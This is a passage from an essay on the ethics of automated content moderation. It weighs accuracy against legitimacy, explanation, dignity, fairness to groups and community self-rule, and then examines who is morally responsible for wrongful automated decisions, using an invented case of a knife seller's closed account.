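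Howard's account helps the argument from accuracy in two ways. The duty to search for dangerous posts covers far more material than reviewers could ever read, so most posts would go unreviewed without a program, even an imperfect one. Howard also sees removal as protecting people, not punishing the author. A court needs the authority to punish, while pulling a child out of a pond mainly takes skill. If removing a post is more like a rescue, skill should count for a lot in deciding who does it.

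The comparison is weaker for permanent suspensions. Banning a user for last year's posts may prevent future harm, but she can lose all her contacts and photographs, and she is likely to experience the ban as a punishment. Even a purely protective removal can harm an innocent person if it is a mistake, so the platform has to count that harm as well as the threats it stops.

### Harm to reviewers

Human review also does harm unrelated to mistakes. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a US lawsuit by moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. The settlement covered more than 11,000 current and former moderators, who were each to receive at least $1,000.

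In Kenya, 185 former Facebook moderators sued Meta and the contractor that had employed them. A psychiatrist assessed the 144 who volunteered. According to medical reports that reached the press in December 2024, 81% of them had severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, in most cases at least a year after leaving the job. Because these people had sued over their injuries and chosen to be assessed, the figure is a poor guide to how common the disorder is among moderators in general. It is still strong evidence that the work can cause lasting injury.

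The harm to reviewers should count in the comparison. If a program and a team of reviewers made equally harmful mistakes, sparing the reviewers would be a good reason to choose the program. Hash matching spares them from looking at each new copy of a known abuse image. But people still label posts for classifiers, so automation reduces exposure without ending it.

Barnes (2022) argues in *Online Extremism, AI, and (Human) Content Moderation* that technology companies' promises of better AI serve as propaganda that hides the thousands of people who moderate content and the harm they suffer. The prospect of an accurate program in a few years is no reason to deny these people counselling, lower quotas or decent pay today.

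### When there is no agreed right answer

In *Content Moderation by LLM*, the legal scholar Tao Huang (2024) rejects accuracy as the main goal. He argues that platforms have great power over what people can say, without a government's constitutional or democratic authority, so their decisions must be legitimate, meaning that a platform must be able to justify its power in a way that gives people reason to accept it. What legitimacy requires depends on whether a case is easy or hard.

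Easy cases have clear answers, and users mainly want the platform to resolve them correctly, quickly and openly. Hard cases are those on which reasonable people disagree. Huang gives several causes:

- The context may be missing. An American may read "Cheesehead" as a fond name for a Green Bay Packers fan, while a Dutch reader may remember it as a wartime slur.
- The rule may be vague. Facebook removed a post that wrongly attributed a quotation to Joseph Goebbels, under a rule against praising or supporting dangerous people. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews some of the company's decisions, objected that the rule gave no examples of either.
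- Two rules or values may conflict. A famous photograph from the Vietnam War shows a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Facebook first removed it as child nudity, then restored it because of its historical importance.
- The wording of a rule may defeat its purpose. Facebook removed a comment that called another user a "cowardly bot". The Board agreed that the comment broke the rule, but overturned the removal because it conflicted with the company's own values and human rights law.

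For cases like these, Huang thinks a platform should give good reasons and let the people affected take part, for instance by commenting or appealing. He doesn't expect better procedures to produce agreement. The US Supreme Court hears arguments at length and publishes its reasons, yet 26 of the 43 free-speech cases it decided in the 20 years to mid-2024 had dissenting opinions.

His argument challenges the claim that one method makes fewer harmful mistakes, since nobody can simply count mistakes in hard cases, as the sarcastic slur showed. But accuracy still matters in those cases. A moderator who thinks the napalm photograph was taken for sexual purposes has the facts wrong. So a platform can rule out moderators who misunderstand what they see, but it then needs another way to choose among the rest.

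Someone also has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones. Huang proposes that language models do this, and then help with the hard cases by explaining decisions and finding context for reviewers. But if a program wrongly classifies a hard case as easy, the user doesn't get the treatment a hard case calls for. The program might delete the "cowardly bot" comment within seconds, correctly applying the rule as written. A platform that divides cases this way would therefore have to measure how often its program mistakes hard cases for easy ones, which the usual counts of wrongful removals may not show.

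### Whose decisions do users accept?

Researchers have also tested what people think of different moderators. They usually measure perceived legitimacy, meaning how far people accept a moderator's authority, not whether that authority is justified.

In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022), Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues showed 93 American Facebook users decisions on posts that people tended to disagree about. The researchers randomly varied both the decision and who had supposedly made it: a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants rated the decision-makers on trust, fairness and similar criteria, for a total score between 5 and 25.

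Participants rated expert panels 1.8 points higher than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Large platforms mostly use algorithms and contractors, and the difference between those two was too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size. When participants compared all four options directly, 51% called the algorithm the most impartial and 9% chose the contractor. Whether participants agreed with a decision affected their ratings more than who had made it.

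In a larger study, *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,000 Americans about who should decide whether online content is harmfully misleading, telling them to suppose that they disagreed with the decision. On a seven-point scale, experts in the relevant subject scored about 4.2, an algorithm 3.0, and a coin flip and the head of the company 2.8 each. Juries of ordinary people scored in between, and did about as well as experts if they were large, had passed a test of news knowledge and could discuss the case. The survey took place in 2023, so opinions of algorithms may have changed, and it didn't cover paid reviewers.

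Other results are mixed. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, a US survey experiment, found that people supported and trusted AI less for content moderation that replaced human judgement than for any other use tested. Yet *Common sense or censorship*, an experiment with 2,870 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Portugal, found that people saw algorithmic moderation as more transparent than human moderation, especially when nobody gave a reason for the removal. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (2024) cites earlier studies that found no significant difference in fairness or trust between human and AI moderation.

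Some of the variation may come from how hard the posts were to judge. Newswise's *Users question AI's ability to moderate online harassment* describes an experiment in which nearly 400 people used a simulated social network. They trusted an AI's decisions less than those of other users, particularly when it wasn't clear that a comment was harassment. This fits Huang's distinction quite well, since people seem more willing to accept a machine's verdict when the answer is obvious.

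People's behavior after a removal can differ from what they say in surveys. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) examined 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit. Users were less likely to cut back sharply on posting after a removal by a bot than after one by an individual moderator or a shared team account, and more likely to keep posting without repeatedly breaking the rules. However, the researchers identified bots by their usernames, and bots may handle more trivial violations, such as badly formatted titles. The study therefore doesn't prove that people take correction better from a machine, but it also doesn't support the idea that automated removals drive more users away.

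These findings don't give a platform a strong reason to prefer its present reviewers to a more accurate program. The public prefers expert panels and well-informed juries, which could hear only a tiny share of cases. *Under what conditions do social media users perceive borderline content moderation as more legitimate?* also found that, among 607 TikTok users in Indonesia and Pakistan, agreement with the outcome was the most consistent influence on whether they saw a decision as legitimate. If people mainly accept the decisions they like, a platform could seem more legitimate by pleasing the majority, without helping a minority whose posts it wrongly removes.

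### Explaining the decision

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to represent their interests to the institutions that make decisions about them, so they have to know the rules well enough to plan around them, and enough about a particular decision to spot a mistake and object to it. They can't do either if an institution doesn't explain its rules and decisions, even if those decisions are correct.

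Users often lack this information. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users who had posts removed, in which 37% did not understand why and only 18% thought the removal was appropriate. A general answer may not help much. In the three-country experiment, referring people to the community guidelines for more information made them trust the moderator less and see the outcome as less fair.

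If Vredenburgh is right that institutions must explain their decisions, accuracy is not enough, but that doesn't mean a person must make those decisions. A hurried reviewer who clicks "hate speech" in a menu explains very little. A platform might do better by using a program to quote the offending sentence, name the rule and explain why an exception doesn't apply.

A language model's stated reason may not be what led to its verdict, so a platform could commit to being bound by the reason it gives. If the notice says that a woman's post attacked a religious group, and she shows that she was quoting someone else's attack to condemn it, the platform would have to restore the post rather than look for another reason to keep it down. She could then defend herself effectively without knowing how the model works. Vredenburgh is mainly concerned with institutions that people can't easily avoid, so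 the case for such a commitment is strongest where a user depends on the platform, for example to run a shop.

### Judging the particular case

Reuben Binns, a computer scientist who also works on law and ethics, raises a different concern in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). He defends individual justice, the idea that someone should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from other cases. He argues that only human judgement can provide it, because an algorithm's treatment of a new case depends on patterns in earlier ones.

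Suppose a woman posts a photograph of the healed scars on her arm to encourage others to get help. If 95 out of 100 similar photographs promote self-harm, a classifier may remove hers along with the rest. She could fairly complain that her post was removed because of what other people meant by theirs. Giving the classifier more information, such as the caption, would make the mistake less likely, but in Binns's view it would still be generalising from other posts, only from a smaller and more similar group.

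Meehl had considered a similar problem, in which a formula might predict that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. However, experts find such exceptions too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that when clinicians could override a formula, they reversed more correct conclusions than wrong ones.

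So if individual justice is worth having for its own sake, platforms may have to accept more mistakes to achieve it, and other users will suffer from them. A platform could reasonably accept this when deciding whether to close someone's account permanently. It would be much harder to justify for every deleted comment, especially as a reviewer with fifteen seconds per post also relies on patterns. Language models blur the contrast with human judgement. A model can read the woman's caption and apply an exception for recovery to her post, and people may disagree about whether this is individual judgement or just very detailed generalisation.

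### The right to a human decision

Christine Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that handing some decisions to AI can degrade human dignity even if the AI always reaches the same conclusions as human experts. Someone facing life in prison, for example, deserves a decision from a person who understands what that sentence means for a human life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. She thinks the people who hand over the decision also lose something, because they stop exercising moral judgement and responsibility for one another.

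She limits the argument to high-stakes decisions by people with special duties to those affected, such as doctors and judges. Removing a rude joke is not such a decision, but deleting a dead relative's account that a family uses as a memorial comes closer. If dignity requires a human decision here, having a person click the button isn't enough to meet her standard, because the person also needs time and attention. A contractor who sees the memorial for twelve seconds between two violent videos has no chance to appreciate what it means to the family.

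*A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, is largely critical of such a right, although Susienka cites Huq as an advocate. Huq finds no general justification for it in accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual treatment, or wider effects on society. He suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, enforceable in court, would usually protect people better. The dispute has practical consequences because some laws already give people a right to human review of certain automated decisions.

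Huq's reply works well against arguments that value human decisions for what they achieve. If people need reasons or a chance to respond, an institution can build those into an automated process. The reply is less effective against Susienka, who thinks the attention of another person is itself a form of respect. A defender of automation could answer that an institution also shows respect by choosing the method least likely to wrong someone. For most users who lose a post, that kind of respect seems more valuable. This is less obvious for the family, who might accept a slightly higher risk of error to have the decision made by someone who had looked through the memorial and understood it.

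### Rules that belong to a community

In a self-governing forum, applying the rules is part of how members decide what the rules mean. Neumann and colleagues worry that a language model would change this process even if members still wrote the rules. Members might reword a rule because the model keeps misreading it, and moderators might keep the prompt secret to stop people from evading it. The community's norms would then gradually adapt to what a particular model can apply. The model also relies on past uses of language, but members may have started using a word differently last month.

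On this view, a model that matches the moderators' decisions perfectly could still weaken a community's self-government. But respecting self-government also means that a community may choose automation for itself. Wikipedia did so with ClueBot NG, a program that has looked for vandalism on the English-language edition since 2010. It scores each new edit and automatically reverses those above a threshold. Volunteers approve bots before they can operate on Wikipedia, and editors can report ClueBot NG's mistakes.

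Unusually, the bot's operators first choose the largest share of good edits that it may wrongly revert, and then calculate the threshold from edits that people have already labelled. According to the bot's documentation, an earlier limit of 0.25% let it catch about 55% of vandalism. The operators later lowered the limit to 0.1%, and the share of vandalism it caught fell to about 40%.

The change shows how much weight they gave to each kind of mistake. If 5% of edits are vandalism, then out of 100,000 edits, the stricter limit prevents about 143 wrongful reverts but lets through 750 more acts of vandalism. The stricter limit makes sense only if a wrongful revert is more than about five times as bad as a missed act of vandalism.

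That is plausible on Wikipedia because people look for vandalism too. In 2011 the bot stopped working several times, and Geiger and Halfaker studied the effects in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). Edits took almost twice as long to be reverted, but human editors and other tools eventually removed the vandalism. Wrongful reverts can do more lasting damage, since other research has found that newcomers are less likely to stay if someone rejects their good-faith edits.

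ClueBot NG therefore partly addresses the worry about communities. Wikipedians wrote the rules, published the error limit and can overrule the bot. They let it handle only blatant vandalism, and editors still settle disputes about neutrality or sources. A commercial platform could easily publish an error limit too, but its users would still have no say in setting it.

### When the same people bear the mistakes

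A lower total number of mistakes can also hide a change in who suffers them. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 1% of everyone's permitted posts. A program that replaces them wrongly removes 0.5% for most users, but 6% for the one user in twenty who writes in a particular dialect. If everyone posts equally often, the program's average is under 0.8%, so it makes fewer mistakes than the reviewers, but users who write in the dialect wrongly lose six times as many posts as before.

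Huang argues that even if a system were 99.99% accurate, there would be reason to worry if LGBTQ users or racial minorities suffered most of the remaining errors. The concern is realistic, since some classifiers have flagged African American English far more readily than other English. *Who Should Set the Standards?* also cites research finding that political conservatives, transgender people and African Americans have their content or accounts moderated more often than other users. This is a good reason to check whether more of the decisions about these groups are wrong, though it doesn't prove that they are.

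Repeated mistakes against one person can also do more harm than the same number spread across many people, and a simple count of wrongful removals doesn't measure this difference. Someone who wrongly loses one post a year may ignore it, while someone who loses one every week may stop writing about her religion or leave the platform.

A defender of automation can reply that human reviewers are prejudiced too, and that patterns in a program's mistakes are easier to find and perhaps to correct. Both points are fair, but they support automation only if the platform measures errors for each group. A useful test is whether any group could reasonably object to the change. If the program reduces the risk for dialect speakers as well as for everyone else, nobody can complain that the platform has made them worse off for other people's benefit. But if it raises the risk for dialect speakers, the platform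 owes them a better justification than a lower average error rate.

### Where fewer mistakes are enough

Whoever makes fewer mistakes should make the decisions where people agree about the right answer, nobody has a special claim to a human decision, and no group fares worse under the more accurate method. Copies of known abuse images meet these conditions, as do most spam and blatant vandalism. Plainly visible nudity may also meet them, except in medical, artistic and news images. In these cases, a platform that chose a less accurate moderator would find it hard to justify that choice to someone harmed by an avoidable mistake.

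For disputed hate speech, the argument that whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide also needs a premise about whose judgement should count as correct. For permanently removing an account, it needs reason to believe that the user can get an explanation and a real hearing, and perhaps that a machine's verdict is compatible with respect for her. In a self-governing community, the members must also consent. The argument can't establish what the rule should be, because a moderator can only make mistakes in applying a rule that somebody has already chosen.

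Even in the easier cases, whether a program should make the decisions depends on what the platform compares it with. A program that does less harm than hurried reviewers may do more than careful ones, and a company that rushes its reviewers can't treat their error rate as the best people can do. If Howard is right that platforms must take reasonable steps to prevent harm, the company has to consider how its reviewers would do with more time, unless the extra cost would be unreasonable.

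## Who is morally responsible when an automated decision is wrong?

Suppose Nora sells handmade kitchen knives through her account on a large platform that bans the sale of weapons but allows kitchen knives. A program gives her account a score of 0.93 for weapon sales, above the platform's threshold of 0.90, and closes the account. By the time anyone corrects the mistake, she has lost a month's income and several regular customers.

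Several people contributed to this mistake. A policy team wrote the rule and its exception. An outside vendor built a general image-recognition model, and the platform's engineers trained it further on labelled pictures of weapons. A manager chose the threshold after looking at test results, and an executive approved the system for closing accounts without human review. None of them had heard of Nora. Even if the program makes fewer mistakes than reviewers would, she can ask who is morally responsible for this one.

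### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers think that causing a harm is not enough to make a person morally responsible for it. *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) sets out two further conditions. The person must in some sense have controlled whether the harm happened (the control condition), and she must have known, or should have known, that her action could lead to it (the epistemic condition).

Philosophers disagree about what each condition requires. If control requires intending the outcome, nobody controlled the closure of Nora's account, because nobody meant to ban a maker of kitchen knives. John Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead require that a person's behaviour come from her own psychological mechanisms and that these respond to moral reasons. The manager could meet that standard, provided she would have picked a different threshold if someone had given her a good reason to.

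The main dispute about knowledge is over when ignorance excuses someone from blame. Suppose an engineer never thought to test the program on kitchen knives. According to Michael Zimmerman, she is to blame only if her ignorance resulted from something she knew was wrong, such as skipping a check she knew she ought to make. George Sher thinks she can be to blame even if she never noticed a lapse, provided her ignorance came from her own traits, such as carelessness.

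A human reviewer who closed the account after looking at Nora's photographs would probably have met both conditions, because the reviewer could have left the account open and could see what the knives were for. A program made the decision instead, and it isn't obvious that anyone is responsible for it in the way the reviewer would have been.

### How learning machines lead to a gap

Andreas Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that sometimes nobody is responsible. He began with ordinary machines. If a machine works as its manual describes, its operator is responsible for what happens, because she knew from the manual what to expect and so had control. If it doesn't, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is to blame.

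Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagined a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the technician loses the vehicle in a hole. In a second version, the vehicle steers itself, using what it has learned on Mars about which ground is easy to cross. If it falls into a hole, the technician gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and free of errors, and that the decision depended on what the vehicle recorded after landing.

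He thought programmers had been losing control in stages. The author of a conventional program writes every instruction and can find and correct every error. In a neural network, the knowledge is spread across a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so developers have to infer what it has learned from tests. If the system also goes on learning while in use, it keeps changing after the tests, and it has to make mistakes in order to improve. His argument can be put in three steps:

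1. It is just to hold someone responsible for a machine's action only if she had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the actions of learning machines.
3. Therefore it is unjust to hold anyone responsible for those actions.

Matthias called these cases the responsibility gap. He thought society could not do without such machines, so it would have to deal with the gap both morally and legally.

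Nora's case fits the argument only in part. The engineers can't tell from the model's numbers why it classified a chef's knife as a dagger. But if they trained the program, tested it and then released it unchanged, the program that closed her account was the one they had tested, and it was no longer learning. Matthias also had in mind machines that work where no expert is available, such as a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, whereas the platform has reviewers and chose not to use them for closures. He did count economic reasons among those that make supervision impossible, but somebody controls the decision to save money.

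### Four barriers to accountability

Someone may meet both conditions of responsibility and still never have to answer for a wrong decision. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability that explain how this happens with computers. She used Joel Feinberg's account of blame, which holds that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applied the barriers to machine learning.

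Nissenbaum called the first barrier "many hands". When many people contribute to a system, it is hard to tell whose contribution caused the harm. The vendor may have trained its model on too few pictures of kitchen knives, or the platform's engineers may have labelled some of them as daggers. Each can blame the other, because the vendor sold the model for general use and the platform applied it to a special purpose. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a solvable technical problem.

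The next barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every classifier makes mistakes. Engineers even distrust a perfect test score, which usually means the model has memorised its training data. But the closure of Nora's account may have been preventable, if a few hundred more pictures of kitchen knives in the training data would have kept it open. The mistakes people accept as inevitable also change. Computer scientists could have dismissed unfair treatment of minorities as an unavoidable result of biased data, but many set out to prevent it.

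People can also blame the computer. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, since the bullet helped cause the death but intended nothing. Cooper and colleagues describe a subtler version, in which people blame the system's known error rate. Suppose engineers promise that a program will detect tumours with 94% accuracy, and it does. They can excuse every mistake by saying the program is performing as expected, as if nobody had decided that 94% was good enough. If a patient objects that an overall rate doesn't excuse the mistake in her case, they can call the mistake a bug, and if she rejects that, they can go back to the rate.

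The last barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but use their terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the harm those products do. Vendors also refuse independent audits, claiming that their models are trade secrets. Courts can decide whether such terms are valid, but even valid terms don't settle whether anyone owes Nora an apology.

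All four barriers could keep Nora from finding someone to answer for the decision even if one person was plainly at fault. Her failure to find anyone is therefore weak evidence of a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense.

### Is there really a gap?

In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) defines a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories allow us to assign and how much we strongly feel that somebody should bear. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because nobody expects anyone to be responsible for the storm.

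The survey reports a more exact definition by Johannes Himmelreich. A gap exists when something that is barely an agent does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. There is no gap in blame if Nora's photographs were so ambiguous that a careful reviewer would have made the same mistake, because that reviewer would not have been to blame either. The best candidates for such a gap are mistakes that no attentive person would make, such as taking onions for naked bodies.

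One argument against the gap is that the platform controls the policy even if it doesn't control each decision. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, either nobody is to blame for the harm, or the blame is indirect and belongs to designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. They think the question is whether a machine's level of risk is morally acceptable. On this view, Nora should ask whether the platform was entitled to run a system that closes as many innocent accounts as this one does.

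Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, reaches a similar conclusion by describing responsibility as a flexible process that can adapt to new technologies. According to Da Silva, Tigard suggests that when nobody is to blame, other practices, such as giving reasons, can sometimes be enough. If someone at the platform told Nora what had gone wrong and restored her account, she might not feel the need to blame anyone.

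Peter Königs, by contrast, accepts that autonomous robots create responsibility gaps but denies that these need be a problem, according to Champagne in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*. Champagne answers that this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already says that something is missing. They disagree partly about words. Whatever "gap" implies, someone can believe that nobody deserves blame for closing Nora's account and that this is nothing to worry about, provided she gets it back. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) goes further, arguing that the concept itself is defective and should be replaced with two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

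### Knowing how many, but not who

How much the people at the platform knew depends on the tests they ran before launch. Suppose the tests predicted these results for a year:

| Threshold | Weapon sellers removed | Accounts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.97 | 15,000 | 300 |

The manager chose a threshold of 0.90, which removes 4,000 more weapon sellers than the higher one would and wrongly closes 700 more accounts. Nora's account, which scored 0.93, is one of those 700. She would have kept it at the higher threshold, so the manager clearly had a kind of control over what happened to her.

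The manager also knew that the system would close innocent people's accounts. A platform using the machine in the earlier worked example could likewise expect 9,730 wrongful removals per million posts. If mistakes are independent and *n* are expected, the chance of making none is about e⁻ⁿ. That is about 1 in 22,000 when *n* is ten, and practically zero when *n* is a thousand.

She didn't know that Nora would be one of the thousand, and Matthias thought this mattered. In a footnote he considered the claim that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He answered that the figure doesn't rule out errors, so it doesn't help settle who is responsible for one. He is right that such a figure can't predict how a machine will treat a particular person. But people are often responsible for harming someone they couldn't have named in advance. A builder who leaves an open pit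 in a busy footpath can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know who would fall in.

However, knowing the expected number is not enough for blame. City planners who open a new road can predict that some people will die on it, but hardly anyone blames them for each death. The road differs from the pit because its benefits may justify the risk and because good planners take precautions.

Matthias made a similar point about the cancer program. Its designers deliberately made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms. He thought it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand, because the programmer had chosen the less dangerous mistake and society had accepted the risk. Nora's platform has a weaker defence, because society didn't choose the threshold of 0.90 and nobody told the users how it would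 harm them.

Whether the manager is to blame therefore depends on whether her choice was reasonable. That depends on how dangerous the extra 4,000 weapon sellers are and whether the platform had a better way to spare people like Nora. It could have sent every account scoring between 0.90 and 0.97 to a reviewer. At ten minutes each, those 4,700 accounts a year would take about 780 hours, less than half of one person's working year. If careful review would have caught most of the 700 mistakes and the platform refused to pay for it, blame seems fair.

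The manager should also have looked beyond the average, which can hide a much higher risk for one group, as with the dialect speakers discussed earlier. If the program closes the accounts of 40 of the platform's 200 knife makers, their risk is 1 in 5, compared with 1 in 2,000 across all two million permitted accounts. The engineers have a good excuse for not knowing who Nora was, but a poor one for not testing the program on kitchen knives. The rule expressly allows kitchen knives, and testing them could have revealed the higher risk.

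If instead the tests were thorough, the threshold was reasonable and no affordable precaution would have helped, nobody is to blame, but the platform still has a duty to repair the harm. Feinberg gave the example of a hiker who survives a blizzard by breaking into an empty cabin and burning the furniture. The hiker did nothing wrong but owes the owner compensation. Nora likewise lost her account because the platform was protecting other people from weapon sales, and there is no good reason why she should bear that loss. The platform owes her the account, an explanation and perhaps the lost income. A platform has this duty if it knows how many mistakes to expect, but it is to blame only if it also made a bad choice or failed to take a precaution.

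### Too many people to ask

In *AI and Responsibility*, Maximilian Kiener (2024) argues that the problem with AI is too many responsible people, not too few. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame the driver, but we would be appalled if he called the death bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not stop in time.

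Kiener calls this strict moral answerability. A person is answerable for a harm, even if she did nothing wrong, if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. He draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who couldn't take the children to the beach today as planned has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. Similarly, a driver who had a duty to avoid hitting people but hit someone has a reason to do the next best thing.

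On this view, nearly everyone involved in closing Nora's account owes her an answer. The policy team had a duty to write a clear exception, the engineers to test for it, the manager to weigh the mistakes, and the executive to make sure people could get their accounts back. None of them is excused because others were also responsible. Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with less for each person when more people share it. Having contributed only a little may weaken someone's obligation to answer, or make it reasonable to ask others first, but it doesn't remove the obligation.

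His account excludes some people. Suppose the platform also had a fraud filter that would have closed Nora's account an hour later if the weapons program hadn't. The people who built the filter did not cause the closure, so they are not responsible for it. The vendor's engineers are a harder case. They contributed to the closure, but they built a model that hundreds of customers might use for different purposes. They probably had a duty to describe the model's limits, but it is less clear that they had to guard against wrongful account closures on one customer's platform.

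Kiener admits that having so many answerable people creates a difficulty. Nora can't question forty people, and picking one of them would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that the problem becomes easier if one of them volunteers to take responsibility. The volunteer gives others permission to hold her answerable, and she isn't creating responsibility out of nothing, because she was already answerable. A platform could arrange this in advance by naming an official who answers for wrongful closures and can reverse them.

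Critics may reply that people who worry about a responsibility gap want someone to blame, not just someone who is answerable. Kiener asks in response what blame would add once a fair system of answerability exists. He doesn't rule out blame, since people's answers may reveal that somebody was at fault. Such a system works well for Nora, who mainly wants her account back and an assurance that she won't lose it again. But the manager has more reason to run proper tests if she expects to be blamed for skipping them than if she expects only to have to explain herself.

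### Taking responsibility without being to blame

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame for what an autonomous system does, but thinks the people who made it should still take responsibility, as parents often do for their children. If a small child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner, we expect the parents to apologise, see whether the cousin is hurt and help clean up. Parents who only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

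Goetze calls the relationship behind this expectation moral entanglement. It exists where it is unclear how far a person's own agency extends into what someone or something else does. The engineers did not directly control Nora's program, but they chose its training pictures and decided when it had learned enough, so their intentions still affect how it behaves. Their profession also ties them to the program. A strong entanglement obliges a person to take responsibility, while a weak one only gives them some reason to.

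In an essay for the Blog of the APA, Goetze says that this applies to the organisations that use a system as well as to those who build it. They should explain its decisions, apologise for its mistakes and try to fix them. If nobody can explain how it decides, they should replace it. That last requirement would rule out much current moderation software, including some that makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives.

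Goetze and Kiener would often ask the same people to do the same things, but they disagree about what Nora is entitled to. Kiener thinks she has a right to an answer from anyone who meets his two conditions. On Goetze's view, a weakly entangled person who said nothing would be ignoring a good reason to speak, but not necessarily failing in a duty.

The comparison with parents is imperfect because parents can usually repair the damage their child does, while the engineers can't reopen an account, pay for lost sales or change the threshold. Some of them may also have left the company. Nora might welcome a sincere apology from an engineer, but she has to turn to the company for most of what she needs.

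### The company as the responsible party

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that certain organised groups are moral agents, and that their responsibility is more than the sum of their members' responsibility. He and Philip Pettit had earlier proposed that such a group must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand the options and obtain evidence about them, and control what it chooses. A platform that writes rules, tests programs and sets thresholds seems to meet these three requirements.

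Da Silva retells an example of Pettit's that shows why members' responsibility may fall short. Pettit describes a committee deciding on a pay cut, but the same thing could happen at Nora's platform. Suppose three executives agree to launch the program only if a majority thinks the program is accurate enough, the rule is clear enough, and appeals are quick enough.

| | Accurate enough? | Rule clear enough? | Appeals quick enough? | Would launch it? |
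|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Executive B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Executive C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each question | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Every question gets a majority, so the company launches the program, although all three executives would have decided against it. Each voted consistently and can deny having wanted the outcome. If List is right, Nora can still hold the company responsible, because the company made the decision. The executives also bear some responsibility, because they accepted this way of voting and could have objected when they saw the result.

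Holding the company responsible is also practical, because it keeps the records, has the money and will still exist after the engineers have left. But individuals may use this to avoid blame. If the manager ignored a test report about kitchen knives, she is responsible as well as the company. Matthias has come to emphasise corporate power. In an interview with The Irish Times (2023), he said that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, as well as rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule".

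List has also proposed that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or someone has agreed beforehand to accept liability for it. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Da Silva objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous. He also doubts that an agreement alone can fill a responsibility gap, because it plausibly does so only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. This doubt matters less to Nora, who is better off with a company that has promised in advance to compensate people than with one she has to argue with.

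### Are some gaps welcome?

John Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. Some choices are tragic, in that every option sacrifices something important, and whoever makes them has to live with the choice. Letting a machine choose can spare people that burden.

Some moderation decisions may do harm either way. A video of a massacre may be the only evidence of a crime, but it may also humiliate the victims' families. Reviewers who decide many such cases may feel guilty whatever they choose. They already suffer a good deal from the work, so relieving them of this guilt would help them.

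Nora's case isn't tragic, because the rule allowed her knives and the right decision was to leave her alone. The choice of threshold is closer to tragic, since any setting either lets through some weapon sellers or closes some innocent accounts. But the manager shouldn't be relieved of that burden, because if the thousand mistakes trouble her, she may look for a way to reduce them. Danaher's argument therefore suits individual hard cases better than the policy behind them, and even in those cases the platform would still have to repair the harm it did.

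### Agency laundering

The platform may also make it harder for Nora to see that anyone was responsible. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) describe a wrong they call agency laundering, in which people use a process or a technology to obscure their responsibility. They compare it to money laundering, which hides illegal income by mixing it with legal income.

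Their simplest example involves no computers. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of those who teach it. She appoints a committee whose members she knows will abolish it, and afterwards tells the teachers that the committee decided. Laundering, as Rubel and colleagues define it, has five parts, which look like this in Nora's case:

1. The platform is morally responsible for how it closes accounts.
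2. It gives a program a causal part in closing them.
3. It implies that the program has morally important qualities, such as being neutral or reliable.
4. This obscures the platform's own part in the outcome.
5. As a result, the platform fails to account properly for something it is responsible for.

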